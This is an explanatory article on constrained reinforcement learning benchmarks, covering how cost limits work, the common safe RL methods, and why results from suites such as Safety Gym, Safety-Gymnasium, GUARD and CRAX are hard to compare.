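# Constrained reinforcement learning benchmarks and the comparability of safe RL results

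## What is a constrained reinforcement learning benchmark?

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping a separate quantity, the cost, under a set limit. The cost usually stands for unsafe events such as collisions, falls or speeding. A benchmark consists of simulated tasks that return both a reward and a cost at every step, so that researchers can compare methods on the same tasks. Researchers call a published set of such tasks a suite, and many suites exist.

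The agent is the program that learns. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current work the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action, and training adjusts the network. An episode is one run of the task from a fresh start up to a maximum number of steps, and the return is the total reward over the episode.

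### Reward, cost and the limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a benchmark suite from OpenAI. One of its simplest tasks has all the usual parts of a constrained reinforcement learning benchmark. A small robot called Point, which can only turn and drive forwards or backwards, has to reach a goal circle on a flat floor. It earns reward for moving towards the circle and more for entering it, after which the circle moves to a new place. Other circles on the floor are hazards. The robot can drive through them, but each step inside one has a cost of 1, while every other step has a cost of 0. Ray and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps and allowed an average cost of 25 per episode, so the robot could spend an average of 2.5 per cent of its time in hazards and still count as safe.

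Researchers write this problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action; the constrained kind adds one or more costs, each with a limit. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

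Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ is the episode length and $d$ is the cost limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes the average over many episodes, needed because the floor layout and the robot's actions vary between episodes. The sum of the $c_t$ is the episodic cost. A policy that meets the condition is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), like many others, use a discount factor to give later steps less weight in both sums, whereas Ray and colleagues count all steps equally in their experiments.

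A result therefore consists of two numbers, the return and the amount of constraint violation, which need to be read together. A robot that hardly moves will rarely enter a hazard, but it will also get no reward. Something close to this happened with Safety Gym's four-legged robot, Doggo. Across its six constrained tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, a common safe RL method, exceeded the limit by only about 2 per cent as much as an unconstrained agent did, but its return was 0.0 on a scale where the unconstrained agent scores 1.

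Safety constraints need not reduce performance so much. In *CRAX*, a newer suite, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) traced single episodes of a Point robot on a similar goal task. An agent with no constraint drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

### Why cost stands apart from reward

A designer could instead fold the hazards into the reward by subtracting a fixed penalty for every step inside one. One of Ray and colleagues' two objections to this is that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. Suppose that each shortcut through a hazard gives the robot 1 extra unit of reward and takes ten steps inside the hazard. The robot then gets the most reward by taking every shortcut if the penalty is below 0.1 per step, and by taking none if it is above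 0.1. A limit of 25 would permit two or three shortcuts per episode, but no penalty would make the robot prefer that number. In a real task, the threshold differs between hazards, and the designer can find it only by training the agent.

Results from Tomilin and colleagues support this. They trained an agent with the cost subtracted from the reward, then checked whether its cost stayed within a limit of 25 on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The agent met the limit on seven tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty during training, met it on seven, eight and eight tasks respectively, though with low rewards. Someone could presumably have found a better fixed penalty for each of the harder tasks, but only through the kind of search that a stated limit is meant to make unnecessary.

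The other reason is that a fixed penalty may lead to a safe policy in the end and still permit any number of accidents during training. Ray and colleagues want the limit to hold throughout training. The CMDP formula does not guarantee this, because it constrains a single policy and an agent goes through thousands as it learns. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that policies in the middle of training often break the limit under the most popular constrained methods. To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues also report a cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. A limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a rate of 0.025.

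A common objection is that constraints only move the difficulty elsewhere, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that an agent can learn a cost function from human feedback, as it can a reward function. They also conjecture, without testing it, that prohibitions should carry over between jobs better than goals do, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. Their argument about safety requirements seems stronger. Below a certain level of cost, further reductions no longer make a system usefully safer, and a limit expresses this directly, while a weighted sum of reward and cost cannot.

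### Other forms of constraint

The CMDP formula limits the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes go well over the limit. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs during training for a wheeled robot on a goal task with a limit of 25. With TRPO-Lagrangian, a close relative of PPO-Lagrangian, the mean cost was 16.65, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more.

Some constraints are stricter than the expected-cost form above. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven forms, including that one. A chance constraint limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode, say to 5 per cent. An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay under the limit with probability 1, which in practice means in every episode. A per-step constraint sets a threshold for the cost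 of each step instead of the total, and requires either the expected cost of the step to stay under it or the actual cost to do so with certainty.

Some of these forms imply others. The probability of entering a hazard at least once cannot exceed the expected number of steps in hazards, so a policy that averages 0.05 steps in hazards per episode also satisfies a 5 per cent chance constraint. An expected cost of 25 does not ensure this, because the robot may well enter a hazard in every episode. Tomilin and colleagues nonetheless describe the expected-cost form as the most widely adopted, and most of the methods that papers compare are designed to satisfy it.

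### The methods that recur

Two methods that ignore cost, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), are the starting point for the other methods and a reference for how much return a task offers. Both change the policy in small steps because a large step can ruin it. TRPO limits the average distance between the old and new action probabilities at each update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is simpler. PPO removes any gain from pushing the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

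PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian keep these updates but change what they maximise, to

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ the expected episodic cost. The multiplier λ rises in proportion to the excess while the cost is over the limit, and falls towards zero while the cost is under it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this approach often the most practical one.

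The multiplier reacts late because it adds up past excesses. It keeps rising until the cost is back under the limit, and by then it is too high. The cost drops well below the limit, λ declines, and the cycle repeats. In the shortcut example, λ would swing above and below 0.1, and the robot would shift back and forth between taking few shortcuts and taking most of them. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as what engineers call integral control, and added one term that reacts to the size of the current excess and another that reacts to its trend. The result is PPO with a multiplier set by a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another multiplier rule to counter penalties that lag behind changes in the policy.

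Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam, Held and colleagues, recomputes the trade-off at every update. It looks for the largest estimated gain in reward that keeps the step within TRPO's size cap and the new policy, by estimate, within the limit. Their proof bounds how far an update can exceed the limit, but the bound contains the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 9,900, so the guarantee is quite loose. Errors in the estimates also force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, according to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020). That paper's method, FOCOPS, first solves the constrained problem over all possible policies, then projects the solution onto policies that the neural network can represent (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, *Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023).

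P3O adds a penalty to PPO's objective that is proportional to the predicted excess of cost over the limit, and zero if there is no excess. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a large enough but finite penalty factor yields the same solutions as the constrained update it replaces. The method in Xu, Liang and Lan's *CRPO* (2020) uses no penalty or multiplier. If the estimated cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, the next update raises reward; otherwise it lowers cost.

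Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations so that the policy can depend on it. It aims to satisfy the almost-sure constraint, so a ranking by average cost compares it with methods that attempt something easier. On the wheeled robot, its mean cost was 0.22 and its 99 per cent quantile was zero. Its return was 2.81, compared with 2.91 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Sauté cannot run on tasks where any cost breaks the constraint, because there is no budget to track, so *SHAPO* (2026) omits it from those tasks.

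### What stands behind one score

An entry in a results table, such as the return and cost of PPO-Lagrangian with the Point robot in Safety Gym, depends on at least nine choices. Ray and colleagues made the following choices.

| Choice | Setting in Ray and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|
| Task | Point robot, goal task, first constrained level; a new random layout every episode |
| Cost function | 1 for a step with any unsafe interaction, otherwise 0 |
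| Episode length | 1,000 steps |
| Cost limit | 25 |
| Back-end (the physics engine that simulates the task) | MuJoCo |
| Training budget | 10 million steps |
| Seeds (independent training runs, each with its own random numbers) | 3 |
| Tuning of the method's settings | By hand, for each class of algorithm |
| Scoring rule | Any agent over the limit ranks below every agent under it; among those under it, one agent beats another if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other |

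Only some of these come with the suite. Safety Gym supplies the task and the cost signal but leaves the limit to the user. Tomilin and colleagues also have a Point robot with a goal task, and they too chose a limit of 25. But their suite runs on MJX, a version of MuJoCo for accelerated hardware, and they trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds. The cost of a hazard in their suite can also grow with how far the robot intrudes into it. Two results for "Point, Goal, limit 25" may therefore measure rather different things.

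Papers have repeatedly claimed the best results under such conditions. Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods kept the limit more reliably than CPO, and noted that this contradicted the original CPO paper, whose lead author, Achiam, also co-wrote the new study. A year later, Stooke and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on Safety Gym for the PID-controlled multiplier. Xu and colleagues reported that CRPO can significantly outperform methods that rely on multipliers. Zhang and colleagues reported that P3O beat CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, using five seeds, on one task with a limit of 50 and another with a limit of 0.5. Measures can differ even within one paper. *SHAPO* plots cost against return on two tasks and counts total failures on two others.

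Whether a reader can compare two papers that each report the best safe method depends on how much each of the nine choices changes the results, and above all on whether it changes them equally for every method. A change of physics engine that raised all costs by a tenth would leave the order of methods nearly intact, except where a method was close to the cost limit. Longer training that helped CPO but not PPO-Lagrangian could reverse their order.

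## Which benchmark suites exist, and how do they overlap?

Researchers have published at least nine suites for constrained reinforcement learning since 2019. Three of them, Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and CRAX, reuse robots or tasks from the earlier Safety Gym. The other five were developed separately and mostly cover different domains, such as driving, a first-person video game and power station scheduling. Most problems with comparing results arise among Safety Gym and the three suites based on it, because they use the same names for different tasks.

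### The first tasks

Achiam and colleagues designed their own tasks to test CPO in 2017. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower region. No wall marks the region's boundary, and crossing it only produces cost. In Gather, the agent collects green apples and has to avoid red bombs. They used a point mass and a four-legged "ant" robot in both tasks and a simple humanoid only in Circle, which makes five tasks in all. They built the tasks in rllab, a software library for reinforcement learning research. They wanted the tasks to be easy to interpret, and they used TRPO to check that the best unconstrained behaviour would break the limit.

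Other groups chose their own tasks. In 2019, Ray and colleagues complained that "different papers use different environments and evaluation procedures", which made it hard to tell which lines of research were most promising. Even the measure of safety during training varied. Some researchers compared the cost curves of two methods by eye and preferred the one with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often each agent entered an unsafe state. DeepMind had already released AI Safety Gridworlds, a public collection of safety tasks, but the tasks are small two-dimensional grids, and its designers meant only one of them to measure progress on safe exploration.

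### Safety Gym and the speed-limit tasks

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, whose 18 constrained tasks combine three robots, three jobs and two levels of difficulty. The robots are Point, Car and Doggo. Car has two separately driven wheels and must coordinate them both to turn and to go straight. A robot has to reach goals (Goal), press the right button out of several (Button) or push a box to a goal (Push). Depending on the task, it incurs a cost if it fails to avoid hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons or "gremlins", which are objects that move around the floor. The second level has many more of these obstacles than the first. Nine further tasks have no unsafe objects, so researchers can check whether a method can learn the job at all.

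When OpenAI announced *Safety Gym* in 2019, it described the suite's tasks as richer than existing ones for constrained reinforcement learning and warned that the hardest might be beyond the methods of the time.

Safety Gym could only partly standardise the field, because two papers can both use it and have few tasks in common. It includes a tool for building new tasks from the same parts, so a result "on Safety Gym" may not come from one of its 18 benchmark tasks. Running all 18 with several seeds also takes a lot of computing, and Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six to groups with limited computing power. Four of those six use the Point robot and only one uses Doggo.

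A year later, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* created constrained tasks by adding speed limits to six of MuJoCo's existing standard simulated robots, which learn to walk or run. Each limit is half the speed that an unconstrained PPO agent reached after a million training steps. The tasks have no obstacles, so they test whether an agent can limit the speed that earns it reward, rather than whether it can navigate between hazards. Speed-limited walking tasks later appeared in Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX under the name Velocity.

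### Three suites with other roots

Three more suites date from 2022. Sven Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym has navigation tasks and runs on PyBullet, a physics engine that is an alternative to MuJoCo. Its tasks are the most similar of the three to Safety Gym's.

Safe-control-gym, by Zhaocong Yuan and colleagues, is aimed at both control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers. It simulates simple robots, namely a cart that balances a pole and small drones that fly in one or two dimensions. Its strength is that, besides setting constraints, users can disturb a robot's inputs and state or change physical properties such as its mass. They can then test whether a policy still works when the robot differs from the one it trained on, which matters for moving a policy from simulation to a real robot.

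MetaDrive, by Quanyi Li and colleagues, is a driving simulator that composes many different road scenarios to train agents to cope with unfamiliar ones. It accepts camera images and other kinds of input.

### The descendants of Safety Gym

Ji and colleagues at Peking University released Safety-Gymnasium in 2023, partly because Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, an interface to MuJoCo that is awkward to install and that its developers stopped supporting after 2021. Safety-Gymnasium connects to MuJoCo directly. Ji and colleagues also thought that safe reinforcement learning had too few simulated environments of its own, and that Safety Gym's three robots and three tasks were not enough.

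Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's Point, Car and Doggo robots and its Goal, Button and Push tasks. It adds a racing car, an ant and the tasks Run, Circle and Velocity. Safety Gym also had a Circle task, similar to the one in the CPO paper, but only for debugging and not among its 18 benchmark tasks. Safety-Gymnasium also includes multi-agent tasks, tasks with only camera images as input, and a separate set with two robotic hands that runs on GPUs.

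Ji and colleagues also adjusted the Point and Car models to reduce excessive oscillation as they move. Point scores from Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium therefore come from slightly different robots, even where the task has the same name and layout.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also extends Safety Gym. Zhao and colleagues objected that safe-control-gym has very simple dynamics, that Bullet-Safety-Gym offers few types of robot and only navigation tasks, and that Safety Gym lacks high-dimensional robots such as drones and arms. GUARD includes a drone, two arms, and robots that swim, hop and walk. In a new task called Chase, the robot follows targets that keep moving away from it; in Defense, it has to keep targets out of a protected circle. New hazards include "ghosts", which drift slowly towards the robot. Some tasks and hazards have three-dimensional versions. GUARD combines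 these robots, tasks and hazards into 72 ready-made tasks.

Some of the criticism of other suites by Zhao and colleagues is weaker than it sounds. Safety Gym lacked flight and fixed arms, but it did have a robot with many joints. That robot, Doggo, has 12 controls, three for each leg, whereas GUARD's drone has four and its arms have three and six. Zhao and colleagues also fault Safety-Gymnasium for its limited support of modern methods, although it came with 16 methods and GUARD with eight. GUARD's new movements and pursuing hazards are a better argument for it than the shortcomings of other suites.

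The newest suite is CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology released in June 2026 to make experiments faster. On their machine, Safety-Gymnasium levelled off at between 3,000 and 20,000 simulation steps per second, depending on the task. CRAX runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor and reached between about 340,000 and a million steps per second, although Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few copies ran. Their full set of experiments took two weeks, and they estimate that an equivalent set on Safety-Gymnasium would have taken close to a year.

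CRAX has eight kinds of task. Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity are based on Safety-Gymnasium, and the other four are new. In Height, a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling. In Lift, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping some of its feet off the ground. In Pathway, a two-legged robot must place its feet between hazards, and in Reach, an arm must get to a target without passing over any hazards. Each kind has three difficulty levels.

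### A video game and a power grid

HASARD and SafeOR-Gym take little from Safety Gym beyond the idea of a separate cost signal. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) created *HASARD* to provide harder tasks for agents that learn from images. They argued that existing three-dimensional suites with visual input offer only simple navigation, and that the camera tasks in Safety-Gymnasium are really two-dimensional because nothing moves up or down and the hazards either stay still or follow fixed paths.

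Their suite uses ViZDoom, a research platform built on the engine of the video game Doom, and the agent sees only the player's view. In one of the six tasks, Precipice Plunge, the agent has to get to the bottom of a cave quickly without falling far enough to hurt itself. In Armament Burden, it collects weapons and carries them back to its starting point, and it slows down if it takes more than it can carry. The harder levels change the rules as well as the numerical settings. For example, the third level of Armament Burden adds pits of acid, which the agent can jump over if its load is not too heavy. The researchers acknowledge that a game engine does not reproduce detailed physics, and that most of the actions are key presses instead of the continuous forces that a robot needs.

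*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) has nine tasks from operations research, the field that plans the use of limited resources, and none involves moving a body through space. The researchers, from Purdue University and ExxonMobil, object that nearly all existing suites deal with robots, while industrial problems combine yes-or-no decisions with decisions about quantities.

In the suite's power-station task, the agent decides at each step which generators to run and how much electricity each should produce. A generator that has started must keep running for a minimum time, its output can rise or fall only so fast, and the transmission lines have limited capacity. A bad decision can therefore leave the agent with no good options several steps later, even though nothing like a collision has happened. Other tasks include blending raw materials into products that meet a specification,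 and ordering stock for a supply chain with delivery delays. Some tasks are very large, with up to 4,280 observed values and 272 action values.

Ramanujam and colleagues point out that two earlier suites for such problems, OR-Gym and SustainGym, handle constraint violations by subtracting a penalty from the reward or by ending the episode. SafeOR-Gym reports violations as a separate cost, so that the usual constrained methods, as implemented in the OmniSafe library, can run on it.

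### One name, several tasks

Four suites have a task called Goal that can be run with a robot called Point. The Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium versions are very similar, except that the robot was adjusted. GUARD lets the user choose the type of hazard, so one of its Point tasks has eight ordinary hazards and another has eight ghosts.

CRAX differs most. Its Point robot is a sphere that can move in any direction, unlike the original. The arena is walled and has more goals and denser hazards, which vary in size and, at the top level, in shape. At the two higher levels, eight of the hazards are solid objects that block the robot's way, unlike the hazards in Safety Gym. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the tasks harder because fast simulation permits much longer training. They warn that scores on these tasks are "not comparable to published Safety-Gymnasium numbers".

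The Push task has also changed from suite to suite. The robot pushes a box in Safety Gym and a ball in GUARD, where the ball can roll away. In CRAX it pushes a block that passes through hazards, and at the higher levels the goal moves. The Circle task originally had one safe region inside a larger circle. In CRAX, the boundary restricts the robot along only one axis at the easiest level, while the other two levels restrict it along both axes and place hazards inside.

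Even the numbering can mislead. "Level 2" is the hardest setting in Safety Gym and the middle one in CRAX.

Velocity tasks are the exception, because a standard walking robot and a speed limit define them almost entirely. The ant's speed limit at the first level in CRAX is 2.62 metres per second, the same as in Safety-Gymnasium, and Tomilin and colleagues used these two tasks to check that the suites produce similar learning. Only the first level matches, because CRAX lowers the limit to 1.97 metres per second at the second level and 1.31 at the third.

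The comparison tables in suite papers do not always clarify how the suites overlap, because each tends to list the features that favour the new suite. HASARD is the only suite with every feature in its own table, and CRAX is the only one in its table that fully combines safety, graphics processors and three-dimensional physics. Such tables and surveys can also contain mistakes. In the HASARD paper, Tomilin and colleagues describe Safety Gym as using pycolab, a grid-world engine, but Ray and colleagues built it on MuJoCo.

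### What is still in use

The table lists the nine suites by year.

| Suite | Year | Back-end | Kind of task | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 2019 | MuJoCo, through mujoco-py | Robot navigation among hazards and obstacles | Depends on mujoco-py, unsupported after 2021 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 2022 | PyBullet | Robot navigation | Unclear |
| safe-control-gym | 2022 | PyBullet | Control of a cart and pole and of small drones | Unclear |
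| MetaDrive | 2022 | Bullet | Driving | Unclear |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 2023 | MuJoCo; Isaac Gym for the robotic hands | Navigation, speed limits, several agents, camera images | In working use in 2026 |
| GUARD | 2023 | MuJoCo | Navigation, pursuit and defence, some in three dimensions | Unclear |
| HASARD | 2025 | ViZDoom | First-person video game | Code public since 2025; later upkeep unclear |
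| SafeOR-Gym | 2025 | No physics engine | Industrial planning and scheduling | Code public since 2025; later upkeep unclear |
| CRAX | 2026 | MJX | Navigation, speed limits, posture and foot placement, reaching | Released June 2026 |

A suite can remain available long after maintenance stops, so a group that wants to use one of the "unclear" suites would have to check its recent commit history.

Tomilin and colleagues call Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous control, where actions are quantities such as force or speed instead of button presses. This is their judgement, not a count of papers, and they have a reason to measure themselves against a prominent rival. Recent work is consistent with the claim, though. Tomilin and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium as an outside check on CRAX in 2026. The HASARD paper singled out Safety-Gymnasium's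 camera tasks as the closest existing work in 2025. That same year, Ramanujam and colleagues named Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium as the specialised suites that came before theirs.

The main experiments in these 2025 and 2026 papers use the suites that the papers introduced. This is natural for a paper that presents a suite, but established methods such as PPO-Lagrangian get new scores each time, and few of those scores can be compared with older ones. Older Safety Gym results have a similar comparability problem. Claims such as the one Stooke and colleagues made in 2020 are based on that suite, which Safety-Gymnasium has since largely replaced, with altered versions of two of its three robots.

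### Variety and duplication

A new suite is useful when it tests an ability that older suites do not. SafeOR-Gym is probably the best example. A method that has learned to avoid hazards may still be bad at deciding which power stations to switch on, and navigation tasks cannot reveal that weakness. MetaDrive adds roads and traffic. Safe-control-gym adds deliberate disturbances, which matter for real machines even though its own machines are simple.

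HASARD partly overlaps with earlier benchmarks. It adds learning from a first-person view, which requires the agent to work out distances and remember what is behind it, but some of its tasks are familiar. In Remedy Rush the agent collects items that restore health and avoids items that do harm, which is much the same problem as the 2017 task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs. A method that does badly there may be struggling with the images rather than the constraint. In HASARD's own tests, giving each type of object in Armament Burden a single fixed colour raised reward by 21 per cent at a similar cost, which suggests how much the images matter.

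Duplication is heaviest in navigation. Safety Gym, Bullet-Safety-Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and CRAX all include tasks in which a robot must reach a target without touching certain objects or entering certain areas. There were good practical reasons for some of this duplication. Safety Gym had to be replaced when support for mujoco-py ended, and CRAX is fast enough to let researchers run far more seeds, though neither reason required a new version of the Goal task.

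A second version of a task could serve as a check on the first. If a method won on Point Goal under two physics engines, with everything else the same, its advantage would not depend on the details of one simulator. The existing versions seldom allow that inference. Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX use different robots, arenas, hazards and engines, so if two methods swap ranks on Point Goal between them, nobody can tell which difference was responsible.

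## What do cost and episode length count in each suite?

A reported cost of 25 usually means that the agent accumulated 25 units of cost in an average episode. A unit's meaning depends on the suite, and sometimes on the task. It may be one timestep inside a hazard, one timestep with a forbidden foot on the floor, or several timesteps near a hazard's edge. Episode length also varies, so the agent may have accumulated the 25 units over 200 timesteps or over 2,000.

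### The trigger and the limit

Papers often use the same term for the trigger and the cost limit. The trigger is the physical condition that produces cost at a single step, such as a speed above 2.62 metres per second. The cost limit applies to the average total cost over an episode. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, call both a "cost threshold" in an appendix on the ant's Velocity task.

Changing what triggers a cost affects a task differently from changing the cost limit. The higher levels of CRAX's Velocity task lower the speed that triggers a cost, so the ant has to walk more slowly on almost every step. Lowering the cost limit from 25 to 15 would keep the permitted speed the same but let the ant exceed it less often.

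The threshold that triggers a cost is easy to confuse with the budget for total cost, even within one argument. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) train agents on recorded episodes. In their simplified MetaDrive example, a car earns more reward the faster it goes but incurs a penalty above a speed of 10, and a separate budget applies to the episode's total cost. They call recordings at a speed of 10 "boundary-aligned", a term they otherwise use for episodes whose total cost is close to the budget. But a car that stays at exactly 10 incurs no cost, so it is at the speed threshold while its total cost is nowhere near the budget.

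A picture of a task also doesn't always show what triggers a cost. The robot can hit a fragile vase on the floor in Safety Gym's first-level Goal tasks, and a pillar in its first-level Push tasks, without incurring any cost.

### From an unsafe event to a number

All of Safety Gym's benchmark tasks use the simplest kind of cost, an indicator that is either 0 or 1. The suite returns a cost for each kind of unsafe object and a combined cost, which can be their sum or an indicator of whether any of them was above zero. Ray and colleagues used the indicator, so a robot that hits a gremlin while standing in a hazard incurs a cost of 1, the same as for the hazard alone. The robotic hand tasks in Safety-Gymnasium use a similar rule. One task sets a permitted range for three finger joints, and the cost is 1 whether one joint or all three are out of range.

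CRAX adds simultaneous violations together. In its Goal and Push tasks, the cost from solid hazards and from round hazards that the robot can drive through is

$$c_t=\sum_i c_{\text{col}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{contact with hazard } i]\;+\;\sum_j c_{\text{prox}}\,\max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_j}{r_j}\Big).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is an indicator, $d_j$ is the robot's distance from the centre of round hazard $j$, $r_j$ is that hazard's radius, and $c_{\text{col}}$ and $c_{\text{prox}}$ are weights. A robot that touches two solid hazards at once incurs twice the cost of touching one. In a round hazard, the cost rises from zero at the edge to $c_{\text{prox}}$ at the centre.

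The same path can therefore have very different costs in two suites. If $c_{\text{prox}}$ is 1, a robot that drives at a steady speed straight through the centre of a round hazard averages a cost of 0.5 per step inside it, while one whose straight path passes 0.8 of a radius from the centre averages about 0.13. Under Safety Gym's indicator, both would incur a cost of 1 per step inside the hazard.

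The table gives the main forms. In the formulas, $v$ is speed, $h$ is height, $\tau$ and $h_{\max}$ are the triggers, and $\delta$ is a scaling constant.

| Form | Cost at one step, before weights | Where it occurs | One way to reach 25 if the weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | $\mathbf{1}[v_t>\tau]$ | Velocity, in Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX | 25 steps over the speed limit, by any margin |
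| Sum of contacts | $\sum_f \mathbf{1}[\text{foot } f \text{ on floor}]$, over restricted feet | Lift, in CRAX | 25 steps with one restricted foot down |
| Depth | $\sum_j \max(0,1-d_j/r_j)$ | Round hazards in Goal and Push, in CRAX | 250 steps a tenth of the way into a hazard |
| Squared depth | $\sum_j \max_f[\max(0,1-d_{f,j}/r_j)]^2$, over feet | Pathway, in CRAX | 100 steps with a foot halfway into a hazard |
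| Hinge | $\max(0,v_t-\tau)$ or $\max(0,h_t-h_{\max})/\delta$ | Optional in CRAX's Velocity; standard in its Height | 250 steps at 0.1 metres per second over the speed limit |

An indicator cost is easy to interpret because its total is the number of unsafe steps, but it treats an ant slightly over the speed limit the same as one going twice as fast. Hinge and depth costs reflect severity, but their totals mix how often the agent was unsafe with how badly. They also depend on weights, which Tomilin and colleagues specify only in the suite's code. Doubling a weight halves the unsafe behaviour that a fixed cost limit allows.

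The Safety-Gymnasium paper describes two of its costs inconsistently. One is the Velocity cost, which Ji and colleagues define as the speed itself in the main text but as an indicator of exceeding the speed limit in the appendix. Their results suggest that the indicator applies. Their unconstrained PPO agents had costs between about 900 and 960 with the ant, half-cheetah, humanoid and walker. Robots that move at different speeds would be unlikely to have such similar totals if speed were the cost. An indicator would produce these totals if all four robots were over the limit for most of a 1,000-step episode.

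The other conflict is in the Circle task, where the description assigns a cost to crossing the boundary but the formula assigns one to every step outside it. Unconstrained PPO reached a cost of 420 per episode with the ant at the first level, and the ant could hardly have crossed the boundary that many times, so the formula is probably right. Ji and colleagues write only that entering a hazard produces cost, so a reader has to check the code to find out whether the cost depends on how far inside the agent is.

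### One limit, four episode lengths

If the cost is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and episodes run to full length, a limit of $d$ over $T$ steps lets the agent be unsafe on a fraction $d/T$ of its steps. Tomilin and colleagues apply a limit of 25 to episodes of 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The next table shows one task of each length. Its last two columns assume a cost of 1 per unsafe step.

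| CRAX task and robot | Steps per episode | Simulated time | Unsafe share allowed | Unsafe time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, two-part arm | 200 | 4 s | 12.5% | 0.5 s |
| Lift, six-legged robot | 500 | 25 s | 5% | 1.25 s |
| Goal, Point | 1,000 | 8 s | 2.5% | 0.2 s |
| Velocity, humanoid | 2,000 | 30 s | 1.25% | 0.375 s |

By this measure, the limit is ten times as permissive for the arm as for the humanoid. The length of a step also differs between robots. It is 0.008 simulated seconds for Point and 0.05 for the six-legged robot. Of the four, the six-legged robot is allowed the most unsafe time in seconds, though the arm is allowed the largest share of its episode. A safety rule for a real machine would more likely refer to seconds or separate incidents than to simulation steps.

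The percentages are exact only for the humanoid's task, and only if that task's weight is 1. Reach and Lift add up simultaneous contacts, so the cost of one step can exceed 1, while a step near the edge of a hazard in Goal has a cost below 1.

Dividing by $T$ also assumes that the agent can incur cost throughout the episode. An arm that sweeps over a hazard on its way to a target and then stays at the target has the same total cost after 200 steps as after 2,000. For such one-off events, a longer episode does not make the same cost limit stricter.

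### Discounted formulas, undiscounted results

Ray and colleagues count all steps equally, but Ji and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues write the constraint with a discount factor γ, which multiplies a cost $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$. Both groups set γ to 0.99, yet the costs in their results are undiscounted. Tomilin and colleagues say so. The Safety-Gymnasium costs must also be undiscounted, because some are above 900, and an indicator that was 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

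At a constant cost of $c$ per step, the two totals are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c=c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c=cT .$$

With $c$ = 0.025 and 1,000 steps, the discounted total is about 2.5 and the undiscounted total is 25. A method that applied a limit of 25 to the discounted total would allow 0.25 per step, which would appear in a results table as 250. Even unconstrained PPO reached a cost of only about 100 on the first level of CRAX's Point Goal task, so this limit would probably not restrict the agent there.

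Multiplying a discounted total by ten does not generally recover the undiscounted total, because the discounted total depends on when the unsafe steps occur. Twenty-five consecutive unsafe steps have a discounted total of 22.2 if they begin at the start of an episode, but 0.15 if they begin at step 500.

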